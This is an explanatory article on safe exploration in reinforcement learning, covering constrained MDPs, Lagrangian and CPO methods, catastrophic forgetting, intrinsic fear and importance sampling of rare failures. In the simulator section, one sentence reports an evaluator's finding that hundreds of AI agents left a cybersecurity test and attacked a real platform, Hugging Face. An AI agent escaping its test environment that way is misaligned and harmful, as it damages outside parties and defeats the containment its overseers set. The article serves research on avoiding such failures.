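# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: learning to avoid rare failures and measuring crash rates

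## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trying actions and observing how much reward follows. Safe exploration is the problem of learning this way when some trials could do damage that is unacceptable even once, such as a walking robot breaking a leg in a fall, a helicopter hitting the ground, or a factory arm striking a worker. This is difficult because an agent must try unfamiliar actions to learn much, but it cannot be sure beforehand what will happen when it does.

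### Basic terms

Suppose a two-legged robot carries parcels across a warehouse. At each moment it is in a *state*, which includes its joint angles, speed, body tilt and distance from the edge of the loading dock. It chooses an *action*, such as a step to the left, then moves to a new state and receives a *reward*, such as one point per metre of progress. The new state depends partly on chance, because floors are uneven and parcels shift. An *episode* runs from the start of a trip until the robot delivers the parcel, falls or runs out of time. This set-up is called a Markov decision process.

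A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and take the average over many episodes:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The most important value function here is the *Q-function*. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expected sum for an agent that starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply take the action with the highest Q-value. The policy that always does this is the *greedy policy*.

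Early in training, the Q-values are mostly wrong, and a greedy robot might settle on the first clumsy way of walking that gets it across the room. So the agent gathers data with an *exploratory policy*, which sometimes takes actions other than the one the agent rates highest. The simplest version, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and acts greedily the rest of the time.

Suppose the robot is at the edge of the loading dock and can take four actions, one of which is a step over the edge, and its Q-values already rank that step last. The greedy policy never takes it. An ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 takes it on 2.5% of visits, or one in 40, because its random draws ignore the Q-values. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as blind to risk in this sense.

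### The problem as posed in 2016

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues point out that exploration in an Atari game can at worst lower the score, whereas in the real world a bad action can destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot escape. Epsilon-greedy does nothing to avoid this, and neither does R-max, which treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. More sophisticated exploration could even be worse, because a robot that follows a coherent plan to investigate the unexplored edge of the dock will reach it, while one that jitters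 at random mostly stays where it is.

Engineers often guard against the danger with hand-written rules. They might program a robot helicopter to gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground, overriding its policy. This is a simple *blocker*, a component outside the policy that replaces unsafe actions. Amodei and colleagues accept that hand-written rules work when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubt that anyone could list every danger for an agent that runs a power grid. They are also optimistic because danger is often predictable from very little knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know almost nothing about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

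They proposed six remedies:

- Change the objective, so that rare disasters weigh more than they do in an average. The agent might maximise its worst-case return, or accept a penalty for variance.
- Learn from expert demonstrations, and limit how far later exploration departs from them.
- Explore in a simulator. Some real-world exploration will probably remain necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation.
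- Explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm. A quadcopter high above the ground has time to recover, and so does a walking robot over a thick mat.
- Permit only those actions from which a trusted policy could still recover. A dive is fine if the trusted policy can pull out of it.
- Ask a human about risky actions. The agent may act too often or too fast for this, so it has to pick out the few actions worth a question, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

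Demonstrations, simulators, safe regions, trusted policies and human overseers all bring in knowledge from outside the agent's own trials, but a change of objective does not. A worst-case objective sets how heavily the agent weighs a disaster, but it helps little against a disaster the agent has no way to predict.

García and Fernández had made nearly the same distinction a year earlier. Their survey divides the field into methods that change the optimisation criterion and methods that change the exploration process, through outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Work on the criterion goes back at least to Matthias Heger in 1994. In an example of his that the survey reproduces, one policy earns 311 points on average and another earns 310 (leaving aside a small term common to both), but their worst outcomes are 44 and 310. An agent that maximises the average chooses the first policy for one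 extra point, while an agent using Heger's worst-case criterion chooses the second. But in 2003 Chris Gaskett tested Heger's learning rule on a simulated cliff and found it extremely pessimistic. In 2005 Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki included the probability of entering an error state in the objective. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel later required that the agent always be able to return to its safe starting state, which rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

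The survey defines safe reinforcement learning as covering safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A good deal hides in that "and/or".

### Three requirements

The phrase "avoid falling" can become mathematics in several ways, and they permit very different numbers of falls. The most common is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a separate cost. Let $c_t$ be 1 at a step on which the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to solve

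$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $d$ is the budget, here the average number of falls allowed per episode. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued for this as the standard formalism, because a designer can state an acceptable level of harm much more easily than the penalty that would produce it.

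The second way limits the probability that an episode contains any failure at all. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint chance constraint:

$$\Pr_\pi\big[\,s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } t\le T\,\big]\le \delta$$

The strictest version allows no failure at any step:

$$\Pr_\pi\big[\,c_t=0\,\big]=1\quad\text{for every } t$$

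*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses these almost-sure constraints, which must hold even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples of applications that need them.

A robot that meets an expected-cost budget of 0.01 falls per episode also meets a probability cap of 0.01, because the probability of at least one fall can never exceed the expected number of falls. But a robot that can get up and fall again may meet the cap and still exceed the budget. If it falls ten times in one episode out of every 200 and never in the others, its probability of falling is 0.005, which is under the cap, but its expected number of falls is 0.05, five times the budget. If a fall ends the episode, the two quantities are equal.

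Discounting breaks this relation. Many CMDP algorithms multiply a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, as they do with rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a fall, so a robot that always falls late could fall in 7% of its episodes and still meet a limit of 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, corrects for this by assigning a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requiring the expected total to be at most zero. This guarantees the probability cap if costs are not discounted; if they are, the probability can exceed the cap by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$. The cumulative constraint still rules out some policies that the cap would allow.

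Over 100,000 training episodes, a budget of 0.01 catastrophes per episode permits about 1,000 catastrophes. A probability cap of 0.01 permits about 1,000 episodes with a fall, and at that rate the first would come, on average, around the hundredth episode. The no-failure requirement permits no falls, and to have a 99% chance of meeting it for the whole run, the robot would need a failure probability of about one in ten million per episode.

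It also matters whether the budget applies only to the final policy or to every policy in the sequence π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every episode $n$, where $J_c$ is the expected cost, and prove that their algorithm achieves this with high probability under certain assumptions. But because $J_c$ is an expectation, an algorithm could meet this requirement in every episode and still produce the 1,000 falls.

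Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is ill-posed without prior knowledge, since nobody can certify a policy as safe in a world that might behave in any way. They therefore assume a rough model of the robot's dynamics with a known bound on its error, plus at least one starting policy that stays within budget under every model inside that bound. A no-failure guarantee needs similar assumptions, and Wachi and colleagues note that such almost-sure constraints usually lower the reward a policy can earn.

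### Penalties that adjust themselves

The standard way to solve a CMDP is to turn the constraint into a penalty, but a fixed penalty is hard to choose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with several penalty weights. At a weight of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred very high safety costs, and at a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

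Lagrangian methods let the penalty weight λ adjust during training. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each round λ changes according to how far the measured cost was from the budget:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

where α sets the speed of adjustment. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that pays a fine for every collision: the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

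The formula also shows why this does not prevent failures during training. λ rises only when the cost has gone over budget, so the robot has to fall too often before the penalty for falling increases. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that λ amounts to a running total of past violations, and that control systems of this type tend to overshoot and oscillate. The proofs that such methods converge also rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many bad policies before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues damp the swings by making λ respond to the current violation and its trend as well. This reduces violations a good deal, but λ still reacts to cost that has already been measured.

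For a related reason, some theoretical guarantees are weaker than they look. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that earlier analyses let errors cancel, so a policy that far exceeds the safety limit can be offset by a later one that stays well below it. The average then meets the limit, even though later caution does not undo earlier damage such as a robot's broken leg.

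Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every intermediate policy near the budget. It changes the policy in small steps and computes a fresh penalty for each step from data on the current policy. In theory the new policy's expected cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where η limits the size of the step and ε measures how much the new choice of actions changes expected future cost in the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400 times ε. An ε of 0.00001 would already allow an overshoot larger than the whole 0.01 budget. This is a worst case, and in their own experiments CPO stayed close to the limit throughout. Achiam and colleagues nonetheless acknowledge that approximation errors can produce a bad step, after which the algorithm makes an update purely to bring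 the cost down. By then the robot may have fallen.

Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget, and credit only one of them, which is not CPO, with a safety guarantee during training. Ray and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, across 18 simulated environments. At the end of training, its excess over budget was just 2.6% of ordinary PPO's, but its cost per step over the whole of training was about 25% of ordinary PPO's. Some of that cost was within budget and so was not a violation, but the final policy still looks much safer than the training that produced it.

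### Training failures and the crash rate

That leaves two quantities to keep apart. *Training failures* are the catastrophes that happen while the agent learns. The *crash rate* is the probability that one fixed policy causes a catastrophe in an episode drawn from a stated distribution of conditions. If $p(\pi)$ is the probability that an episode under policy π ends in a catastrophe, then over $N$ training episodes

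$$\mathbb{E}[\text{training failures}]=\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{\text{train}}(\pi_n),\qquad \text{crash rate}=p_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{final}})$$

(counting at most one catastrophe per episode). The sum on the left covers exploratory policies in training conditions, while the quantity on the right usually concerns a greedy policy in whatever conditions the designer cares about, so the two may have no terms in common.

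Suppose the warehouse robot trains in a harness that takes its weight whenever it tilts too far. It never falls in 100,000 episodes, but it has also never had to deal with the results of leaning too far, and may well have learned to use the harness as a support. Without the harness it falls in one episode out of five, so its crash rate is 0.2 even though it had no failures in training.

A second robot trains on thick mats with cheap spare legs and falls 20,000 times in 100,000 episodes. Many of those falls happen early, when its policies can barely keep it standing. Others are caused by exploration alone, which also gave the robot on the dock a one-in-40 chance of stepping off even though its Q-values were already right. With exploration switched off, the second robot's finished policy falls once in a million episodes.

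Competitions and benchmarks have not always measured behavior both during and after learning. García and Fernández mention a 2009 helicopter control contest that judged performance only after the learning phase. The winning entry started from copies of error-free teacher policies, which probably spared it crashes during learning, but the ranking did not count those crashes. Ray and colleagues recommend that any measure of safety during training include all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate test runs. A crash rate applies only to the frozen policy on which it was measured, because further training changes the policy and can make the agent forget past failures.

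How much training failures and the crash rate matter depends on where the agent learns and how long it then works. Falls in a simulator use only computing time, so a designer who trains entirely in simulation can ignore them and focus on the crash rate. For a robot trained in the physical world, both matter, and even a low crash rate can mean more falls after training than during it. A robot that falls 100 times in training and then makes ten million deliveries at a crash rate of one in 10,000 will fall about 1,000 more times on the job.

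## Why agents miss rare failures and forget those they have seen

An agent may take a disastrous action because it never encountered the disaster in training. It may also take one after dozens of disasters, because later training has overwritten what it learned from them. The agent's behavior looks the same in both cases, but a better memory can't prevent the first kind of failure because the agent has no earlier disaster to remember.

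### A crash that is missing from the data

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut past the loading dock. The shortcut earns 1 extra point, but with probability 0.00001 the robot crashes and loses 1,000,000 points. The expected loss from crashing is 10 points per try, so the shortcut loses 9 points on average.

Now let 1,000 copies of the robot try the shortcut 10,000 times each. The probability that any one copy sees no crash is

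$$(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.905$$

About 905 copies have no crashes and estimate the shortcut's value at +1. Another 90 have one crash, and their average is 1 − 1,000,000/10,000 = −99, eleven times worse than the true value of −9. About five have two or more. The estimates are correct when averaged over many copies, but no single robot can arrive at −9, because its average is +1 if it never crashes and −99 or lower if it does.

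A larger penalty would not help the 905 robots that have not seen a crash, which would still estimate +1 even if the penalty were a billion points. A worst-case objective would not help them either. A robot needs about 300,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. It needs about 100 crashes, or ten million tries, to estimate the crash probability to within roughly 10%.

Greedy learning then causes more crashes. The 95 robots that crashed give up the shortcut, but the other 905 keep using it until they crash too, which takes each of them another 100,000 tries on average.

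*Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) formalizes the problem for a simple class of environments in which some transitions are rare. Within a limited training time, Q-learning may not get close to the correct Q-values. If the agent has stored a rare event, training again on stored experience does reach them, because it spreads the event's effect through the other Q-values.

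### How a network forgets a crash

If the robot kept its Q-values in a table, with one entry for each state and action, a low entry for stepping off the dock would stay low for as long as the robot avoided the edge, because no update would change it. Real robots have far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead. The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses the same weights for the dock edge and the middle of the warehouse, so training on one also shifts the Q-values for the other. Researchers call this loss of old learning *catastrophic forgetting*. The term describes how much the network forgets, whether or not the forgotten material concerns catastrophes.

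A DQN trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that records the state, action, reward and next state for each. At every update it draws a random batch from the buffer and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Replay buffers usually have a fixed size and discard the oldest steps first. If the buffer holds a million steps, a robot that stays upright that long has no falls left to train on. Some safety methods discard old data on purpose. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) teaches an agent to estimate how many steps separate it from an unsafe state, and drops the oldest experience so that the estimates fit the current policy.

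An unlimited buffer only slows the forgetting. If an agent has fallen 100 times in ten million steps, one stored step in 100,000 is a fall. With 32 steps to a batch, a fall appears about once in 3,000 batches. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe how the agent learns to avoid the catastrophe, examples of it fade from the data, and nothing stops the network from drifting back until the agent crashes again. They compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember to avoid them.

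A large penalty does not break the cycle, because it enters training only through the target $y$ of the step on which the crash happened. While that step is in the buffer, a penalty of a million points sharply lowers the Q-value. Once the step leaves the buffer, no target contains the penalty, whatever its size.

Agents may forget a skill as its examples leave the replay buffer. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost most of its ability to park in perpendicular spaces soon after the second layout began. So did Drama, an agent that trains inside a learned model of its environment. SAC, which uses a million-step replay buffer, kept the skill until about step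 1.25 million, when new data had replaced half of the perpendicular examples. Nolle and colleagues offer the buffer as a likely explanation, and the timing fits. However, they measured an ordinary skill with half a million steps of data, and the data from a single crash would leave the buffer all at once rather than gradually.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues propose keeping catastrophes in a separate memory, where new experience cannot push them out. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent copies the last $k_r$ states before it into a *danger buffer*, where $k_r$ is called the *fear radius*. Earlier states from the episode go into a *safe buffer*, along with states from uneventful stretches. With a fear radius of 5, the robot's last five positions before it fell off the dock count as dangerous and the rest of its trip counts as safe.

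A second network, the *fear model* $F$, learns to tell the two apart. Each training batch takes half its states from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. The output $F(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the predicted probability that a catastrophe will follow within $k_r$ steps. The DQN then trains as before, except that its target includes a penalty for entering a state that the fear model rates as dangerous:

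$$y^{\text{IF}}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues raise it gradually from zero because starting with large values made training unstable.

The DQN can still forget. If the robot stays away from the dock, its replay buffer soon contains no states near the edge, and its Q-values there may drift upwards as before. But the danger buffer keeps the fear model's training examples, so the penalty returns as soon as the robot comes within range of the edge, early enough for it to turn back. Catastrophes are rare, so this buffer stays small enough to keep permanently.

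Because of the even split between the buffers, the fear model's score is better read as a warning than as a probability. Suppose a certain forward lean makes up 1% of the danger buffer and 1% of the safe buffer. The fear model will score it at about 0.5, even if the robot has leaned that way thousands of times and fallen after only a few. $\lambda F$ can therefore greatly overstate the expected loss.

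An agent with too much fear might give up a lot of reward, so Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ be the average reward per step. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the original task and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy once the fear penalty applies. If $\pi^*$ visits danger states with probability at most ε, then

$$\eta(\pi^*)\ \ge\ \eta(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\epsilon$$

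This follows because $F$ is never more than 1, so the penalty lowers the score of $\pi^*$ by at most λε. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well as $\pi^*$ does with the penalty. Removing the penalty cannot lower the best policy's score.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent gives up at most 0.005 of average reward. With λ = 40, the value used in one of the experiments, the bound is uninformative once ε passes 2.5%, because the possible loss is then larger than the largest possible reward. The theorem also doesn't limit how many catastrophes happen before the agent learns $\tilde\pi$, and it assumes that training finds the best policy.

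A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks as the number of training samples grows, but the constants are large. For a model class with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1,000, the bound on the error rate does not fall below 100% until the fear model has been trained on more than 3.2 million samples.

### Adventure Seeker, Cart-Pole and Atari

Lipton and colleagues designed a toy game, Adventure Seeker, to make forgetting easy to see. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves 0.01 left or right each turn (plus random noise of about the same size), and earns a reward equal to the position. Going past either end is fatal. A good policy climbs to a point near the top and turns back when it gets too close to the edge. The DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it started moving right every turn, which takes a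 player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped dying within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A perfect policy never drops the pole, yet the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. With intrinsic fear at a radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the radius to 20. In the more successful runs, the fear model often produced scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which let the DQN distinguish mild danger from certain failure.

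They also tried a simpler fix, training the DQN on catastrophic states more often than those states occurred, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. This suggests that the agent needs a warning in the states leading up to a crash as well as a memory of the crash itself.

Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a factor of 0.5, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The results were less clear. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced deaths. In Seaquest, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same, perhaps because the agent found ways to trade lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the DQN earned no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the intrinsic-fear agent learned to cross. That is a large improvement, but it shows little about forgetting because the DQN never learned the game.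 The two toy problems are much better evidence about forgetting than the Atari games.

### Whether newer agents still forget

Agents can forget how to avoid failures, at least when their task changes. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid of ice without falling into holes, then retrained them on a second map with the holes in different places. Back on the first map, the share of safe episodes had fallen from 100% to 10%, although the agents received a signal showing which map they were on. The retrained policies still chose a safe action in 88% of the squares next to a hole, but unsafe actions in a few squares along the route were enough to make most episodes unsafe.

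A common defence is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It raised the share of safe episodes in this test from 10% to 60%. In the parking experiment, Nolle and colleagues found that PPO's success rate on earlier layouts still fell by an average of 76 percentage points with the best EWC setting, compared with 90 without EWC. *SafeAdapt* calculates a range for each weight so that the policy provably stays safe on the first map while every weight is within its range. If a weight leaves its range, the method moves it back. All its episodes on the first map stayed safe. The proof requires a finite world and a rule that identifies every dangerous action.

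Methods designed for safety can forget too. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence. The arm was supposed to avoid tipping a coffee mug that stood in the way. With constrained policy optimisation (CPO), it tipped the mug much more just after the switch from faucet to button, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. The same spike appeared when the button task came round a second time, which looks more like forgetting, though unfamiliarity with the task could explain part of the first spike.

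Coursey and colleagues also tested Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a fixed penalty for unsafe steps. It avoided the spikes but succeeded at only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button also has fewer chances to hit the mug. Safe EWC did better on an easier problem, where a simulated cheetah had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. It earned about as much reward as CPO, broke the limit no more often than CPO did, and lost much less of its performance between visits to the same task.

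Agents built on large language models also forget past failures, although they usually store lessons as text and leave the network's weights unchanged. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, showed agents a past failure, then a series of unrelated episodes, and then a situation where they could make the same kind of mistake. The agents avoided the mistake less often as the number of unrelated episodes increased. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, note that an agent that corrects a mistake just by trying again is equally likely to repeat it in a new session. When they stored each lesson in a small set of extra weights and kept the original network frozen, the recovery rate over three encounters with a task nearly doubled.

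The mistakes in these experiments are all common enough to count and more common than the one-in-100,000 crash. A failure that rare would leave far fewer examples to preserve.

### Why the fear model still needs catastrophes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) still uses a separate buffer for unsafe examples. It trains a safety critic, a network that predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps. A fixed share of every batch comes from the buffer, because falls become rarer as the policy improves and the critic would otherwise forget them. The main experiments vary how far ahead the critic looks and do not test what the separate buffer contributes. Looking half a second ahead worked best. Looking a full second ahead made the critic harder to train and often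 too cautious, so a wider fear radius is not always better.

But a danger buffer starts empty, so the fear model has no examples of danger to learn from until the first catastrophe. After 10,000 tries at the shortcut, 905 of the 1,000 robots would still have empty buffers, and intrinsic fear would leave them as confident as before. Even one crash may not be enough. In Cart-Pole, the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the track. An agent that has only seen the pole fall left may learn little about the other three failures.

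Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, try to train an agent to avoid catastrophes without relying on its own experience of them. They give it a few short image sequences of dangerous behavior and penalize it when its recent observations resemble those sequences. In a simulated sidewalk environment, where death ends the episode without any negative reward, the agent learned to avoid dying. Someone still had to know what the danger looked like and supply the examples. Other methods get such examples from a simulator, or from a person who blocks dangerous actions before they do harm.

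## Making rare failures common in a simulator

A simulator can fill an empty danger buffer with crashes, because a simulated robot can fall off the dock thousands of times and use up only some computing time. That is only true while the agent's actions stay inside the simulation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents went outside a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models.

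Crashes in a simulator do no real damage, but they can still be rare. Suppose the crash on the warehouse shortcut happens when a forklift crosses the robot's path, once in 100,000 tries. If the simulator sends forklifts at that rate, most simulated robots will finish 10,000 runs without crashing, just as most real ones would. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the same difficulty in self-driving cars. The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because a better policy fails less often.

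In a simulator, the designer controls how often forklifts appear and can make them a thousand times as common as in reality. The robot then needs a way to learn from them without overestimating how common real forklifts are.

### Importance sampling

Let $x$ stand for everything random in a run, $p(x)$ for its real probability and $f(x)$ for the loss it causes. The designer wants the average of $f$ under $p$, but runs the simulator with other probabilities $q(x)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ gives

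$$\mathbb{E}_p[f]=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(x)f(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

So the agent can average losses from the altered simulator if it multiplies each one by its weight $w(x)$, a method called *importance sampling*. This requires $q(x) > 0$ wherever $p(x)f(x) \neq 0$.

For the shortcut, where a crash costs 1,000,000 points, the numbers are:

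| | Natural frequency | Raised frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Crash probability | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Weight of a crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Expected loss per run | 0.00001 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 10 | 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10 |
| Average number of crashes in 10,000 runs | 0.1 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the estimated loss after 10,000 runs | 32 | 1 |

Runs without a crash get a weight of 0.99999/0.99, or about 1.01. These 10,000 runs give the same accuracy as ten million runs at the natural frequency. Without the weights, the robot would estimate an average loss of 10,000 points per try and refuse even a shortcut worth 500 points. The same correction works for the cost in a CMDP. If $c_t$ replaces the loss, the weighted average estimates the real expected number of falls.

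If the simulator sent a forklift on every run, each crash would have a weight of 0.00001 and contribute a loss of exactly 10, so a single run would give the right answer. But the robot would never see an ordinary trip, and it has to learn about those too, so the best forklift rate is somewhere between the real rate and one on every run.

### When the designer knows the rare event

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) gives a way to find that rate during learning. The method covers events that occur independently of the agent's actions, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. The designer must supply a list of the rare-event states, the true probability $p$ of entering them, and a simulator that can change this probability to another value $q$. The rest of the dynamics can be unknown, because they are the same under both probabilities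 and cancel out of the weight, which is $p/q$ after a rare event and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ otherwise.

The algorithm estimates $V(s)$, the expected future reward from state $s$ under a fixed policy. In its simplest form, the update after each step is

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[w\,(r+\gamma V(s'))-V(s)\big]$$

where α is the learning rate. It also keeps running estimates of how much rare events contribute to the value of the state, $T(s)$, and how much ordinary steps contribute, $U(s)$. It then sets

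$$q(s)=\frac{|T(s)|}{|T(s)|+|U(s)|}$$

within limits that keep $q$ away from 0 and 1. On the shortcut, $T$ is about −10 and $U$ about 1, so the simulator would end up sending a forklift on roughly 91% of runs.

Frank and colleagues first tried this on small random Markov chains with an event of probability 0.001. They gave ordinary temporal-difference learning (the same update without weights) 2,300 steps for every step of their own algorithm, and their algorithm's estimates were still more accurate. They then simulated a larger problem, a telecommunications network joining ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years and undelivered traffic brought large penalties. Their algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days per link and converged quickly, while the estimates from ordinary temporal-difference learning swung widely and took much longer to reach the same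 value.

The policy stayed fixed in both tests. The network planner always built a tree of nine links, so the failure of any one link would cut off part of the network. The algorithm could calculate how expensive that was, but it did not look for a better design.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same weights in Q-learning to improve the policy as well. Its agent decides where to run a mobile user's computing job and whether to keep a backup on another server. Servers fail with probability 0.01. In the smaller version of the task, a failure without a backup costs 4,000, while ordinary delays cost between 2 and 10. After training with importance sampling, the agent placed backups away from the main server and had a lower average cost at the natural failure rate than ordinary Q-learning, though its storage costs were higher.

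The learning rate probably explains why ordinary Q-learning struggled even though failures were as common as one in 100. Siew and colleagues used a rate of 0.05 for their own algorithm. At that rate, a Q-value mostly reflects its last 20 or so updates, and there is an 82% chance that 20 steps in a row contain no failure.

### When the simulator has to find it

A designer may know that wind can crash a helicopter without knowing which winds matter. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, start from a simulator with adjustable *environment variables*, such as wind speed or friction, together with their real distribution $p$ and a family of alternatives $q_\psi$ with adjustable parameters ψ. Their method makes two updates after each simulated run τ. It first changes the policy parameters θ in the direction of a weighted policy gradient:

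$$\hat g=\frac{p(\tau)}{q_\psi(\tau)}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat u_t$$

where $\hat u_t$ estimates how much better or worse than a baseline the action at step $t$ turned out. It then changes ψ to reduce the variance of $\hat g$. A condition that seldom appears but produces huge gradients adds a great deal of variance, so the second update makes it more common.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the hills shifted sideways and all penalties were a thousand times larger. OFFER raised the share of these episodes to about 80% when the car could tell which kind of episode it was in, and to about 90% when it could not. An ordinary policy gradient method improved on the normal episodes but made almost no progress overall, because the rare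 episodes dominated the total penalty. For the same reason, OFFER's slower initial learning on the normal episodes was a worthwhile trade-off.

In those two tests, ψ was a single number that set the probability of the rare event, so there was little to discover. A third test is more convincing because it had four adjustable probabilities, and the event occurred only when two triggers coincided. OFFER raised the probabilities of both triggers and again did better than the ordinary method. It also taught a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was usually far away, which the ordinary method failed to do.

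Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, do without weights. Their method, ALOQ, is for simulators that are slow to run. It takes a set of possible policies π, a set of conditions $e$ and the real distribution $p(e)$, and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction, to the return $R(\pi,e)$. From this it can calculate each policy's average return over $p(e)$ and how uncertain that average is. Each round then has four steps:

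1. Choose the policy with the highest value of $\mu(\pi)+\kappa\,\sigma(\pi)$, where μ is the predicted average return, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets how much uncertainty attracts the search.
2. Choose the conditions that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average.
3. Run the simulator and add the result to the model.
4. Run the policy that now looks best, under conditions chosen as in step 2.

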